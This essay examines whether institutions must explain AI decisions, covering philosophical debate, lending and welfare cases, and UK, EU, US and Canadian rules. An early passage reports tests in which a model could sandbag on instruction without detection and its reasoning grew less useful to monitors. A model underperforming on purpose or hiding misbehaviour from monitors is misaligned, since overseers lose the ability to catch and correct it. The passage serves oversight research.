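After a failure, however, good results alone are not enough to send a system forward again. The infant kidney team looked for the causes of the drop and found three it could correct. If it had just retrained the model until the score recovered, it wouldn't have known that another change of image format might cause the same failure. The gate should therefore require the team to diagnose the failure and test that diagnosis, which is much less demanding than explaining the whole model. For example, the team could convert old images to the new format and confirm that the model's accuracy falls.

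Test results are also weaker evidence when a system may behave differently in tests than in real use. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 past coding tasks from inside the company, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would have a 99.5% chance of being detected at least once in a simulation of that size, if the model acts as it would in real use and the monitor notices the behaviour.

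Over the same period, Astra's written reasoning became less useful for monitoring. It was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, and when researchers told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test, it could do so without being caught. According to Transformer, OpenAI admitted that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". In most of these tests, researchers had told the model to evade the monitors, so the results don't show that it does so unprompted. But a gate based only on the number of flags couldn't distinguish a model that misbehaves less from one that hides its misbehaviour better. For such systems, the developer should also have to show that its monitors can still catch misbehaviour planted by testers. A fall in that detection rate should halt wider use, even if every other score has improved.

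## The reasons owed to people affected by a decision

A lender could get good results from a neural network at every stage of release and still be unable to tell applicants why it refused them. If a welfare agency's system is right about 99% of 100,000 claimants, the other 1,000 get the wrong decision, and without reasons they may never find out. Some philosophers argue that institutions owe reasons to the people their decisions bind, however accurate those decisions are. Others object that this demands more of machines than anyone demands of people.

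### The right to explanation

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model that scored teachers so the city could identify and dismiss weak ones. The model was complex and proprietary, and dismissed teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) argues that people have a moral right to an explanation in cases like this.

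She bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to plan around an institution's rules, challenge its mistakes and influence the rules themselves. A teacher who understood IMPACT might have changed how she taught, shown that the city's data about her class was wrong, or argued that the model measured the wrong thing.

This interest supports a right only if it is important and under threat, explanations protect it better than the alternatives do, and nobody could reasonably reject the burden of providing them. Vredenburgh thinks the interest is important enough only when an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it. A court clearly has such power. It is less clear that a bank does, because a refused borrower can try another one, although that won't help her if all the banks use the same model.

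Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to show that explanations are necessary. Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and they are unlikely to see that there is anything to challenge unless the employer says why it considers the test relevant to the job. An auditor might discover the discrimination without explaining anything to applicants, but an audit of overall results could easily miss a mistake in one person's file.

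Vredenburgh limits the burden of explanation by asking institutions for their main rules and the reasons behind them, rather than a trace of every computation. She would also give people free access to experts, much as welfare claimants have caseworkers. Australia's automated system for detecting welfare debts shows how useful it can be to know a general rule. The system estimated a person's fortnightly income by spreading her yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of seasonal work and claimed benefits for the other six, when she earned nothing. The system would assume she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and could demand repayment of benefits she was entitled to. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the system had processed their own case.

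Neural networks are more complex than the Australian rule, and Vredenburgh relies on simpler models that imitate them to explain their decisions. This is the weakest part of her argument, because an imitation can give false reasons. In Rudin's example, a model uses race to imitate one that doesn't. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems may be impossible to explain accurately. When the stakes are high and a system distributes harms or entitlements, she would rule it out if people had no chance to understand how to comply with its rules. When a system distributes benefits such as jobs, she would allow vaguer explanations as long as all applicants were equally well informed.

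Other philosophers reject the right to an explanation or want to replace it. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no such right in most cases. Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations people want and proposes judging the systems by their outcomes. Judging outcomes would protect people as a group. But if a bank turns a woman down because her file contains someone else's debt, she needs to know that the debt was the reason, even if the bank's model has an excellent record.

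### Whether accuracy makes power legitimate

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that opacity undermines an institution's legitimacy even when its decisions are correct. He defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that those who hold it use it rightfully. Someone who can't see the reasons for a decision can't tell whether it is correct or arbitrary. Abiri cites the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them clearly and treat people with respect.

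Abiri's main example of a useful but distrusted technology is social media. The platforms gave far more people a way to speak and organise, yet the public questioned why a few companies should decide what everyone sees. This supports his claim that good performance doesn't guarantee acceptance, but it is weaker evidence about opacity, because people who object to a company's power may still object after it explains its algorithm.

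Defining legitimacy as belief also causes a problem, because a false but reassuring explanation could create the belief just as well as a true one. Abiri himself cites a survey in China in which respondents considered policies, including online censorship, more legitimate when the government followed legal forms, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. He warns that empty procedures can backfire when people see through them, but a deception that nobody saw through would pass his test. Vredenburgh's argument avoids this problem because a false explanation leaves people unable to plan or correct mistakes, whatever they believe.

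Where explaining every output isn't feasible, Abiri would allow an institution to instead publish stable principles for the system, send short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and let people ask for a review. A lender could do all of this under the compensating-safeguards condition, but only if it knew the real reasons to put in the letters.

### The double-standard objection

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect that critics overestimate how transparent people are and so hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard. Hill opposes their argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. He presents it as two premises, first that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and second that, if so, it is a mistake to want the systems to be more transparent.

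A network that decides on loans has to be as transparent as a loan officer working under written rules, which is a much higher standard than being as transparent as a brain. Comparing the network to a human is partly fair, because nobody can trace an officer's decision through her brain, and the reasons she gives may not be the ones that led to her decision. Young (2022) describes research by the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand more transparency from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. But an applicant can question a loan officer, and the bank can make her follow written rules and record which one she applied.

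The other premise is weaker, because if people and machines are equally opaque, both may need to improve. Vredenburgh's argument covers bureaucracies as well as algorithms, and she opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge. Showing that other courts were just as secretive would not justify that court's secrecy.

Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation. Scale could justify this, since a prejudiced loan officer affects only her own applicants, while a faulty network can repeat the same mistake in every branch. This argument applies only to widely used systems. Cost could also justify a higher standard. Vredenburgh suggests that requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for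 people, partly because software can produce explanations cheaply, but this reason holds only if the explanations are accurate.

### Robbins's objection

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, accepts that some decisions need explanations but rejects the principle that AI must be explainable. His argument has three steps:

1. The duty to explain comes from the harm a decision could do, whoever or whatever makes it.
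2. An explanation helps someone control a decision only if that person knows which considerations are acceptable.
3. Anyone who already knows which considerations to use can write them into a rule-based program, so there is no need for machine learning.

He concludes that nobody should leave a decision that needs explaining to a machine-learning system.

Robbins illustrates the first step with his daughter. He expects a reason when she hits her brother but not when she suddenly starts dancing. Similarly, a bank that blocks a suspicious card payment doesn't need to explain the software's alert, because the customer can say whether she made the payment. Another of his examples is a program that checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. A caller needs an ambulance far more than an explanation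 of which voice patterns the program detected. Robbins says the program can't cause harm, because operators would have missed the same cases without it, but that assumes they listen just as carefully once they have it.

The third step of Robbins's argument fails for a refused loan. A lender may know that income, debts and missed payments are acceptable considerations and that race isn't, without knowing how much weight each acceptable one deserves. An algorithm can learn the weights from past loans and produce a scorecard that staff can read. Robbins considers only hand-written rules and opaque machine learning, so he misses this kind of model. People can also recognise a bad consideration without a full list of good ones, as the pneumonia team did when it found the asthma rule. But his argument still gives the lender a good reason not to let an opaque network decide refusals.

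The third step also fails for a tumour scan. Radiologists may know that a growth's shape and density matter, but they can't turn that knowledge into a rule about pixels that finds tumours reliably. The first step works better here because the patient needs reasons for the treatment, and a surgeon can give them without knowing how the network found the tumour. She can say that a biopsy confirmed it, that it is likely to grow and that the operation is less dangerous than waiting. Robbins notes that a heat map of the scan would probably mean nothing to the patient. However, if a hospital refused treatment solely because of the network's score, the patient would be in the same position as the refused borrower.

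### Reasons that explain and reasons that justify

Explaining why a decision happened is different from justifying it, which means showing that it was right. Robbins imagines a chess player who moves a piece because the board will look more balanced. The move may happen to be the best one, but his reason doesn't justify it, so nobody should rely on his advice for the next move. Similarly, an algorithm might label a defendant dangerous because of his race. Even if the label were accurate, a court that relied on that reason would treat him unjustly.

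A reason can also justify a decision without having led to it. Suppose a lender writes to an applicant that her debts exceed its limit, which is true and would justify a refusal, but the network actually rejected her because of her short work history. She spends a year paying off her debts, applies again and is refused again. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, in *Justifiability and AI*, mention the criticism that post hoc explanations are merely rationalisations, and the lender's letter would be an example. People therefore need reasons that both led to the decision and justify it.

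### What counterfactuals let people contest

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask whether counterfactuals give people enough evidence to demand a review of an automated decision. They find that even a true and relevant counterfactual often isn't enough:

| Person | Counterfactual | What else the person needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behm, rejected for a job | A better personality score would have got him an interview | Evidence that his illness lowered the score and doesn't affect his work |
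| Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue | He wouldn't be at high risk if he weren't vegan | The medical knowledge that the pattern doesn't fit him, because his blood disorder tends to cause too much iron, not too little |
| Aisha, refused a mortgage | A lower debt-to-income ratio would have got her approved | The ratio the bank used, so that she can see its records are wrong |

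The bank can choose which counterfactual to show Aisha, so she might never receive the one in the table. Huang and Grote point out that it would be simpler and more reliable to show her the bank's record and ask her whether it is correct.

The counterfactuals that help people contest a decision usually differ from those that help them plan. To plan, they need to hear about things they can change, such as their work experience, but to show discrimination, they need to know what would have happened if something that shouldn't matter, such as their race, had been different. An employer could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that one more year of experience would have been enough, and leave out that he would also have succeeded if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that the applicant should be able to use the fact about race even if the employer's software counts a change of race as larger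 than an extra year of experience.

Checking each protected characteristic separately can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman even if her race or her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. With three characteristics to switch, there are seven combinations to test, and with ten, 1,023. Even testing every combination could miss discrimination through a proxy. If a model uses postcodes in a segregated city, changing only the applicant's recorded race may have no effect.

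Huang and Grote suggest letting people put their own questions to the model, with a caseworker to help them choose what to ask. This would make it harder for a lender to show only convenient counterfactuals. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer private information. Even the best counterfactual shows only that a factor made a difference to the decision, so the lender still has to explain why that factor should matter.

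### Relying on trained judgment

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that people with good character and well-trained judgment can use opaque tools responsibly, provided they know enough about what the tools do. They focus on the military. If an opaque system flags someone as a threat but the operator sees on video that the person is unarmed, the operator can decline to act without knowing why the system made the mistake. They also argue that a system may correctly identify a lawful target yet miss a moral reason not to attack, which an experienced soldier might notice. They don't think anyone could write down all such reasons as rules.

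The operator can catch the mistake because the video provides independent evidence and there is time to look at it. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that people who supervise machines may understand them poorly, defer to them too readily or have too little time to intervene. Earlier evidence supports that worry, since clinicians became less accurate when they used a deliberately biased AI system. Robbins's account of control also counts against relying on judgment alone, because he thinks a person needs to know the considerations behind an output to challenge or overrule it.

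A decision-maker with excellent judgment may still not give the affected person the reasons she is owed. A parole officer who cites only her experience for refusing release is no easier to challenge than a neural network. Huang and Grote add that involving a human decision-maker can make a decision harder to contest, because the affected person then has to find out both whether the machine's recommendation was sound and how the human used it. Institutions should therefore require the human to record the facts she relied on, how they support the decision, and why she followed or rejected the recommendation.

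### Decisions that need reasons however accurate they are

An institution should have to give reasons when it can impose a serious loss on people, or deny them something they are entitled to, and they can't realistically avoid its power. Prison sentences, parole refusals and the withdrawal of welfare benefits are clear examples. For these decisions, the strict condition should apply to whatever determines the outcome. An agency could still use an opaque system to choose which benefit claims its staff should check, as long as being selected doesn't itself delay or reduce anyone's payments and staff base their decisions on evidence the claimant can see.

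Lenders should also give reasons for their decisions when people depend on credit for a home or an education. Vredenburgh notes that detailed explanations matter less where credit is less important or lenders use a variety of models. Since a scorecard often predicts default about as well as a neural network, requiring lenders to refuse people only for reasons they can state should usually reduce accuracy very little. If a network were much better, a lender might use it only to approve people whom the scorecard would refuse, after checking that they could afford the repayments. This would be only a partial solution, because anyone still refused could ask why the network hadn't approved her.

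Good results can justify using AI systems for breast screening, fraud alerts and emergency calls, even without reasons for each output, as long as anyone who then makes a serious decision can give reasons for it.

A person who is owed reasons should be able to see the facts the institution used about her, the rule it applied, and why it considers the rule appropriate. She also needs someone who can change the decision. As Vredenburgh points out, knowing why the state denied her a benefit won't help her overturn the denial if there is no appeals process.

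## What laws and regulators require

The law already imposes part of the duty to give reasons and reconsider decisions. Most of the main binding rules in Britain, Europe, the United States and Canada require an organisation to explain individual decisions, or to test and supervise the system that helps make them. None of these rules bans opaque systems as a class, and the advice to prefer interpretable models appears only in non-binding guidance.

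### The ICO's preference for interpretable models

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) comes closest to the comparative condition. In guidance written with the Alan Turing Institute, the ICO distinguishes social data, which describes people's characteristics and behaviour, from biological and physical data, such as data used in medical diagnosis. An organisation that uses social data should prioritise interpretable models and avoid black boxes because of the risk of bias. More complex models may suit biological or physical data if the purpose is scientific insight or a practical function such as steering a vehicle. If a system uses both kinds of data and directly affects people, the organisation should consider bias as well as safety and performance.

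This also applies when a lender collects unusual data. The ICO treats readings from a phone's sensors and text from social media as social data when they are used in decisions about people. A lender that uses GPS location to estimate credit risk, for example, has to record what the location is supposed to reveal about the applicant.

The ICO accepts the use of a black-box model if the organisation has considered the risks in advance, has the staff and resources to run it responsibly, and has explanation tools that suit the purpose. The organisation should also record why it chose the model, and warn staff and the people affected that the tools give incomplete explanations. The warning is sensible because such tools often mislead.

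The ICO's guidance says organisations should use interpretable methods "when possible and application-appropriate", but it doesn't specify how much accuracy they should give up to do so. A lender whose neural network predicted slightly better than its scorecard could therefore probably comply by recording why it chose the network. However, the ICO is firmer about lending specifically, where it thinks the standards for justifying decisions largely require transparent systems.

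It also allows a lender to train an opaque challenger model to improve its scorecard, as long as the lender documents this. But if loan officers see the challenger's results while deciding on applications, the lender should hold the challenger to the same standard of explanation as the scorecard.

*Explaining AI in practice* describes the ICO's guidance as good practice, not a statutory code. According to *Explaining decisions made with AI*, the regulator has had the guidance under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. Ignoring the guidance is not itself unlawful, but a lender that does so may break the data protection law the guidance is meant to help it follow.

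### Automated decisions in the UK

The UK used to prohibit, with narrow exceptions, decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement and that seriously affect someone. Since 5 February 2026, the 2025 Act has generally allowed them with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The organisation must give the person information about the decision, let her put her side of the case, have a human review it if she asks, and let her contest it.

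The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) interprets the law as requiring more than a general description of the system. A refused borrower might need to know which data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. The lender must understand the rules or factors behind the decision well enough to explain them. On that reading, a lender can't use a network to refuse people automatically if nobody can find out which factors mattered, so the law would have much the same effect as requiring an explanation tool.

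The ICO also recommends a system that leaves an audit trail of its key decision points. A rule list does this easily, but a neural network has no obvious decision points, so a lender would have to approximate this trail with post hoc methods.

A human reviewer needs the authority to change the result and should look at both the data the system used and any new evidence from the applicant. Spot checks don't meet this requirement, because an applicant who asks for a review has a right to have her own case reviewed. The lender normally has a month to respond. The ICO suggests that the system may be faulty if reviewers often reverse its decisions, so lenders can also use these reviews to monitor the system.

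The safeguards don't apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the original decision. A lender could therefore avoid them by having loan officers properly consider each of the network's recommendations, even if the officers couldn't explain the network. Officers who simply approved whatever it recommended wouldn't count as meaningfully involved.

All this detail comes from a draft that the ICO opened for consultation in March (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The contents page of the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still lists the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO must also write a statutory code on the subject. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code probably won't take effect before 2027, but once it does, courts will have to take it into account in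 relevant cases.

### The European right to an explanation

The European Union has kept the prohibition that the UK relaxed. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows fully automated decisions with serious effects only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Regulators enforce it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

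People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated the customer a poor credit risk. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to the customer's data.

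A mathematical formula or a description of every step in the calculation wouldn't satisfy that duty if the customer couldn't understand it. The law firm Hogan Lovells also takes the ruling to mean that a complex description of the algorithm isn't enough on its own. The Court suggested that an agency could give a counterfactual explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

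An Advocate General, one of the Court's legal advisers, wrote in an opinion that explanations have to help people use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. Mondaq's *what constitutes meaningful information about automated decisionmaking* summarises the opinion.

The agency had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that an organisation making this claim must show the protected information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude the right of access in every case that involves a trade secret. This procedure is a reasonable way to handle secrecy, but it doesn't help when a system is too complex to explain.

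The explanation has to describe what the agency actually did, so a plausible justification invented afterwards shouldn't satisfy the Court. But the Court didn't say how faithful a post hoc explanation must be, and it didn't require agencies to use interpretable models.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 applies to the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. The provider must make the system transparent enough for a deployer, such as a bank, to interpret its output and use it properly. The system's instructions for use must cover its accuracy, its known risks and limitations, and any features that help explain its output.

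Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can supervise it. Supervisors must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They also need to be aware that they may trust it too much.

If a deployer makes a seriously adverse decision about someone based on a high-risk system's output, Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives that person the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right applies even if a person made the final decision, so a bank could not avoid it by leaving that decision to a loan officer.

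None of the three articles requires an interpretable model, a comparison with one, or a particular explanation method. The "main elements" of a refusal can be explained without tracing the network's arithmetic. Article 86 covers only uses listed in one of the Act's annexes, such as credit, hiring, public benefits and emergency triage. A system that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device isn't on that list, so a patient has no right under Article 86 to an explanation of how it influenced her diagnosis.

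The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other two, but it depends on the same classification of systems, so applicants probably can't use it before December 2027 either. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a lender could keep using an old network for years without meeting the new standards. Public authorities eventually have to comply for older systems too.

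### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses a completed application normally has 30 days to notify the applicant. The lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Writing that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

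The official commentary on the rule requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered, and suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of employment" can be a sufficient reason, even though it doesn't tell the applicant how much longer she would need to be employed.

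Choosing the principal reasons isn't straightforward even for a scorecard. The commentary lets a lender compare the applicant's points with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Suppose two of the items on a scorecard are income and credit history, and the figures are:

| | Income points | Credit history points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused applicant | 10 | 20 |
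| Average, all applicants | 25 | 30 |
| Average, applicants who just passed | 14 | 32 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is in income (15 points) when she is compared with all applicants, but in credit history (12 points) when she is compared with those who just passed. The second comparison is more useful to someone who wants to be accepted next time, but the lender may use either. The choice is harder with a neural network, because the lender first has to estimate how much each factor contributed, and different methods can give different estimates.

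In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees Regulation B, said in a circular that lenders can't use complex algorithms if they then can't give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. It added in 2023 that a lender can't just tick the closest reason on a sample form if the real one isn't listed. The circulars are interpretations, but the duty to give accurate reasons comes from the regulation itself. In effect, this duty makes explanation tools a legal condition for using opaque networks to refuse credit, since a lender can't lawfully use a network this way if it can't identify the reasons for the refusals.

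In November 2025, the CFPB proposed changes to Regulation B, including on whether lenders are liable for policies with unintended discriminatory effects. The proposal did not alter lenders' duty to give reasons.

### Bank supervision in the United States and Canada

Bank supervisors mainly worry that a faulty model could cause a bank to lose money. In the United States, their main reference was SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026.

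The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says a bank should check that a model is conceptually sound, compare its outputs with real outcomes and monitor it in use. Reviewers should have the expertise, independence and authority to force changes. For some models, the agencies consider it more practical to use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" than to examine the theory behind the model. This is a lenient compensating-safeguards condition, because a bank could support its case for a neural network by showing that it performs well against a scorecard, without explaining how it works.

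The guidance is also unenforceable. The agencies promise not to criticise a bank just for not following it, although they may still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, so each bank has to decide for itself how to control those.

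As part of the change that removed SR 11-7, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also rescinded its handbook on models in the bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the handbook's requirement that banks determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model is explainable enough for its use. SR 26-2 has no equivalent requirement. The agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, so they may return to the subject.

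An American bank can satisfy its supervisors without explaining the neural network it uses for credit decisions, but it still has to give refused applicants accurate reasons. The team that validates the network should test those reasons as well as the network's accuracy.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of its Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues examined the 2023 draft and found that it went further than most such guidelines by expecting validators to make sure that the relevant people could understand a model. E-23 isn't legislation, but OSFI uses its guidelines when it supervises banks and insurers.

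### Trading explanation for performance

Rules like these require closer scrutiny of riskier models, and supervisors often treat a lack of explainability as a risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that explainability then matters most for the models that lack it. This may be reasonable, because a bank that wants to use such a model for an important decision should expect to produce more evidence.

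The International Association of Insurance Supervisors sets out alternative conditions for insurers' use of AI in a July 2025 paper, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. An insurer could deploy only simple, explainable systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and refine its traditional models. It could also deploy complex systems with explanation tools, and consider a simpler model if the risks are high or the tools are inadequate. If the insurer can't achieve the level of explanation it wants, it should consider human oversight and other controls. The paper is guidance for national supervisors and doesn't bind insurers, so its effect depends on which options each country adopts.

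Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, in a paper from an institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), propose a more definite rule for banks and insurers. A firm would first have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for example by showing how much better it performs across very different scenarios. If the model fell slightly short of the standard for explanations but clearly and significantly outperformed simpler ones, the regulator could grant a waiver. This adds safeguards to the comparative condition, because the firm would also have to test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, install automatic cut-offs and be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

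They suggest an additional limit for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Capital requirements depend on risk-weighted assets (RWA), a total in which riskier loans count for more. Regulators publish a standard way to calculate it, and some banks may use their own models instead. With an output floor, the bank has to use

$$\text{RWA} = \max\left(\text{RWA}_{\text{model}},\ \varphi \times \text{RWA}_{\text{standard}}\right)$$

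where φ is the floor. Suppose the standard method gives £100 million and the bank's network gives £50 million. If the bank must hold capital worth 8% of its RWA, the network alone would require £4 million. Under the international Basel III rules, φ is 72.5%, which raises the figure to £5.8 million. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would consider a stricter floor for complex AI models. At 90%, for example, the bank would need £7.2 million.

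A capital floor uses a simple standard calculation to limit the harm when a bank's neural network makes an error that nobody can explain. It depends on the standard method being roughly right, and a strict floor removes much of the bank's incentive to use a better model. It also protects only against the bank holding too little capital. It doesn't help an applicant whom the same network wrongly refuses, so a regulator shouldn't accept a floor as a reason to waive explanations to customers.

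### AI in US federal agencies

The White House sets the rules for most federal agencies' own use of AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system that determines who receives disability benefits would normally qualify.

An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. People affected should be able to get a human review and appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the systems, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

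The memorandum also allows agencies to use opaque systems if other safeguards compensate for the opacity. It doesn't require an agency to try an interpretable model or to explain each output. Other laws may require reasons for a denial of benefits, but where they don't, a claimant could have a right to appeal without knowing what to argue.

### Explaining a vendor's model

Organisations often have to explain models they didn't build. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 British survey in which half of the financial firms that responded said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because these relied on third-party models. The deployer must explain the model using information that the vendor holds and may refuse to share.

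Supervisors disagree about how much a deployer must know about a model. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires firms to treat a third-party model as unfit for purpose if they don't fully understand it. Read literally, this rule comes close to the strict condition for bought models. Japan's regulator accepts that firms may have to validate a model with the best information available. In the United States, SR 26-2 notes that vendors may withhold their code and data, but still describes understanding a model's design and checking its results as sound practice.

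The law sometimes imposes duties on the vendor. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The applicant can then demand an explanation from the agency that calculated the score. Article 13 of the AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to give deployers enough information to interpret the outputs. US lenders have less help. Under the CFPB's 2022 circular, they cannot excuse vague reasons for denying credit by saying they don't understand their own methods.

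Public bodies that use opaque systems can also face constitutional challenges. Houston's school district evaluated teachers with scores from a private company that kept its method secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could verify the scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers pursue a claim that using such scores to dismiss them would deny them due process. The district then settled and agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

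A lender can find and check counterfactuals without seeing the model's code if the vendor lets it query the model freely, but a thorough search may be expensive if the vendor charges per query. The lender also needs to know when the vendor updates the model, because old counterfactuals may no longer hold.

Before buying the model, the lender should therefore have a contract that requires the vendor to supply the main factors behind each output, allow testing, announce updates and let regulators and courts inspect the system. These terms keep the vendor from withholding information, but the vendor of a large neural network may not know the reasons for its outputs either. A lender that can't obtain accurate reasons should not buy the model for decisions it has to explain.

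### The rules compared

| Rule | Form of condition | Legal force | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICO guidance on explaining AI | Comparative preference, with explanation tools for black boxes | Good practice | 2020; under review |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Explanation of the decision, with human review | Binding | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| EU GDPR, as read in Dun & Bradstreet Austria | Explanation of the decision, with a default ban on fully automated ones | Binding | Judgment of 27 February 2025 |
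| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Compensating safeguards, with information for deployers | Binding once they apply | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of the decision | Binding once it applies | Probably usable from December 2027 |
| US Regulation B | Specific, accurate reasons for refusals | Binding | In force |
| SR 26-2 (US) | Compensating safeguards | Unenforceable guidance | 17 April 2026 |
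| E-23 (Canada) | Compensating safeguards; the draft also expected understandable models | Supervisory guideline | 1 May 2027 |
| Insurance supervisors' paper | Menu of conditions from strict to compensating safeguards | Advice to supervisors | July 2025 |
| BIS institute's paper | Comparative, with safeguards and output floors | Proposal | September 2025 |
| M-25-21 (US) | Compensating safeguards | Binding on federal agencies | April 2025; agencies had to comply by April 2026 |

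## Applying the condition to large language models

Most of these rules concern decisions such as lending and hiring, for which an organisation can at least try a scorecard. A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. It can draft a hospital's discharge letters or write software, and nobody has an interpretable model that does the same work. The strict condition would therefore ban language models from high-stakes tasks, while the comparative condition would allow them all. For explanation to be a useful requirement, developers would have to build interpretable language models, work out what happens inside ordinary ones, or confine ordinary ones to small parts of a system that people can otherwise follow.

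### Models built to be readable

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. An ordinary model uses almost all of its weights, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. One likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so some concepts have to share neurons.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this by giving each neuron very few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark.

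For each task, the team looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do it with the rest of the model held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and a later component copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the text. When the team disabled only the circuits, the models did much worse at the tasks.

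Understanding a circuit also let the team predict a mistake. One model keeps track of nested brackets by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. If *k* of the *n* tokens are open brackets, the signal is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{k}{n}$$

Two brackets in 10 tokens give a ratio of 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give only 0.02. The team therefore expected the model to treat long nested lists as if they weren't nested, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

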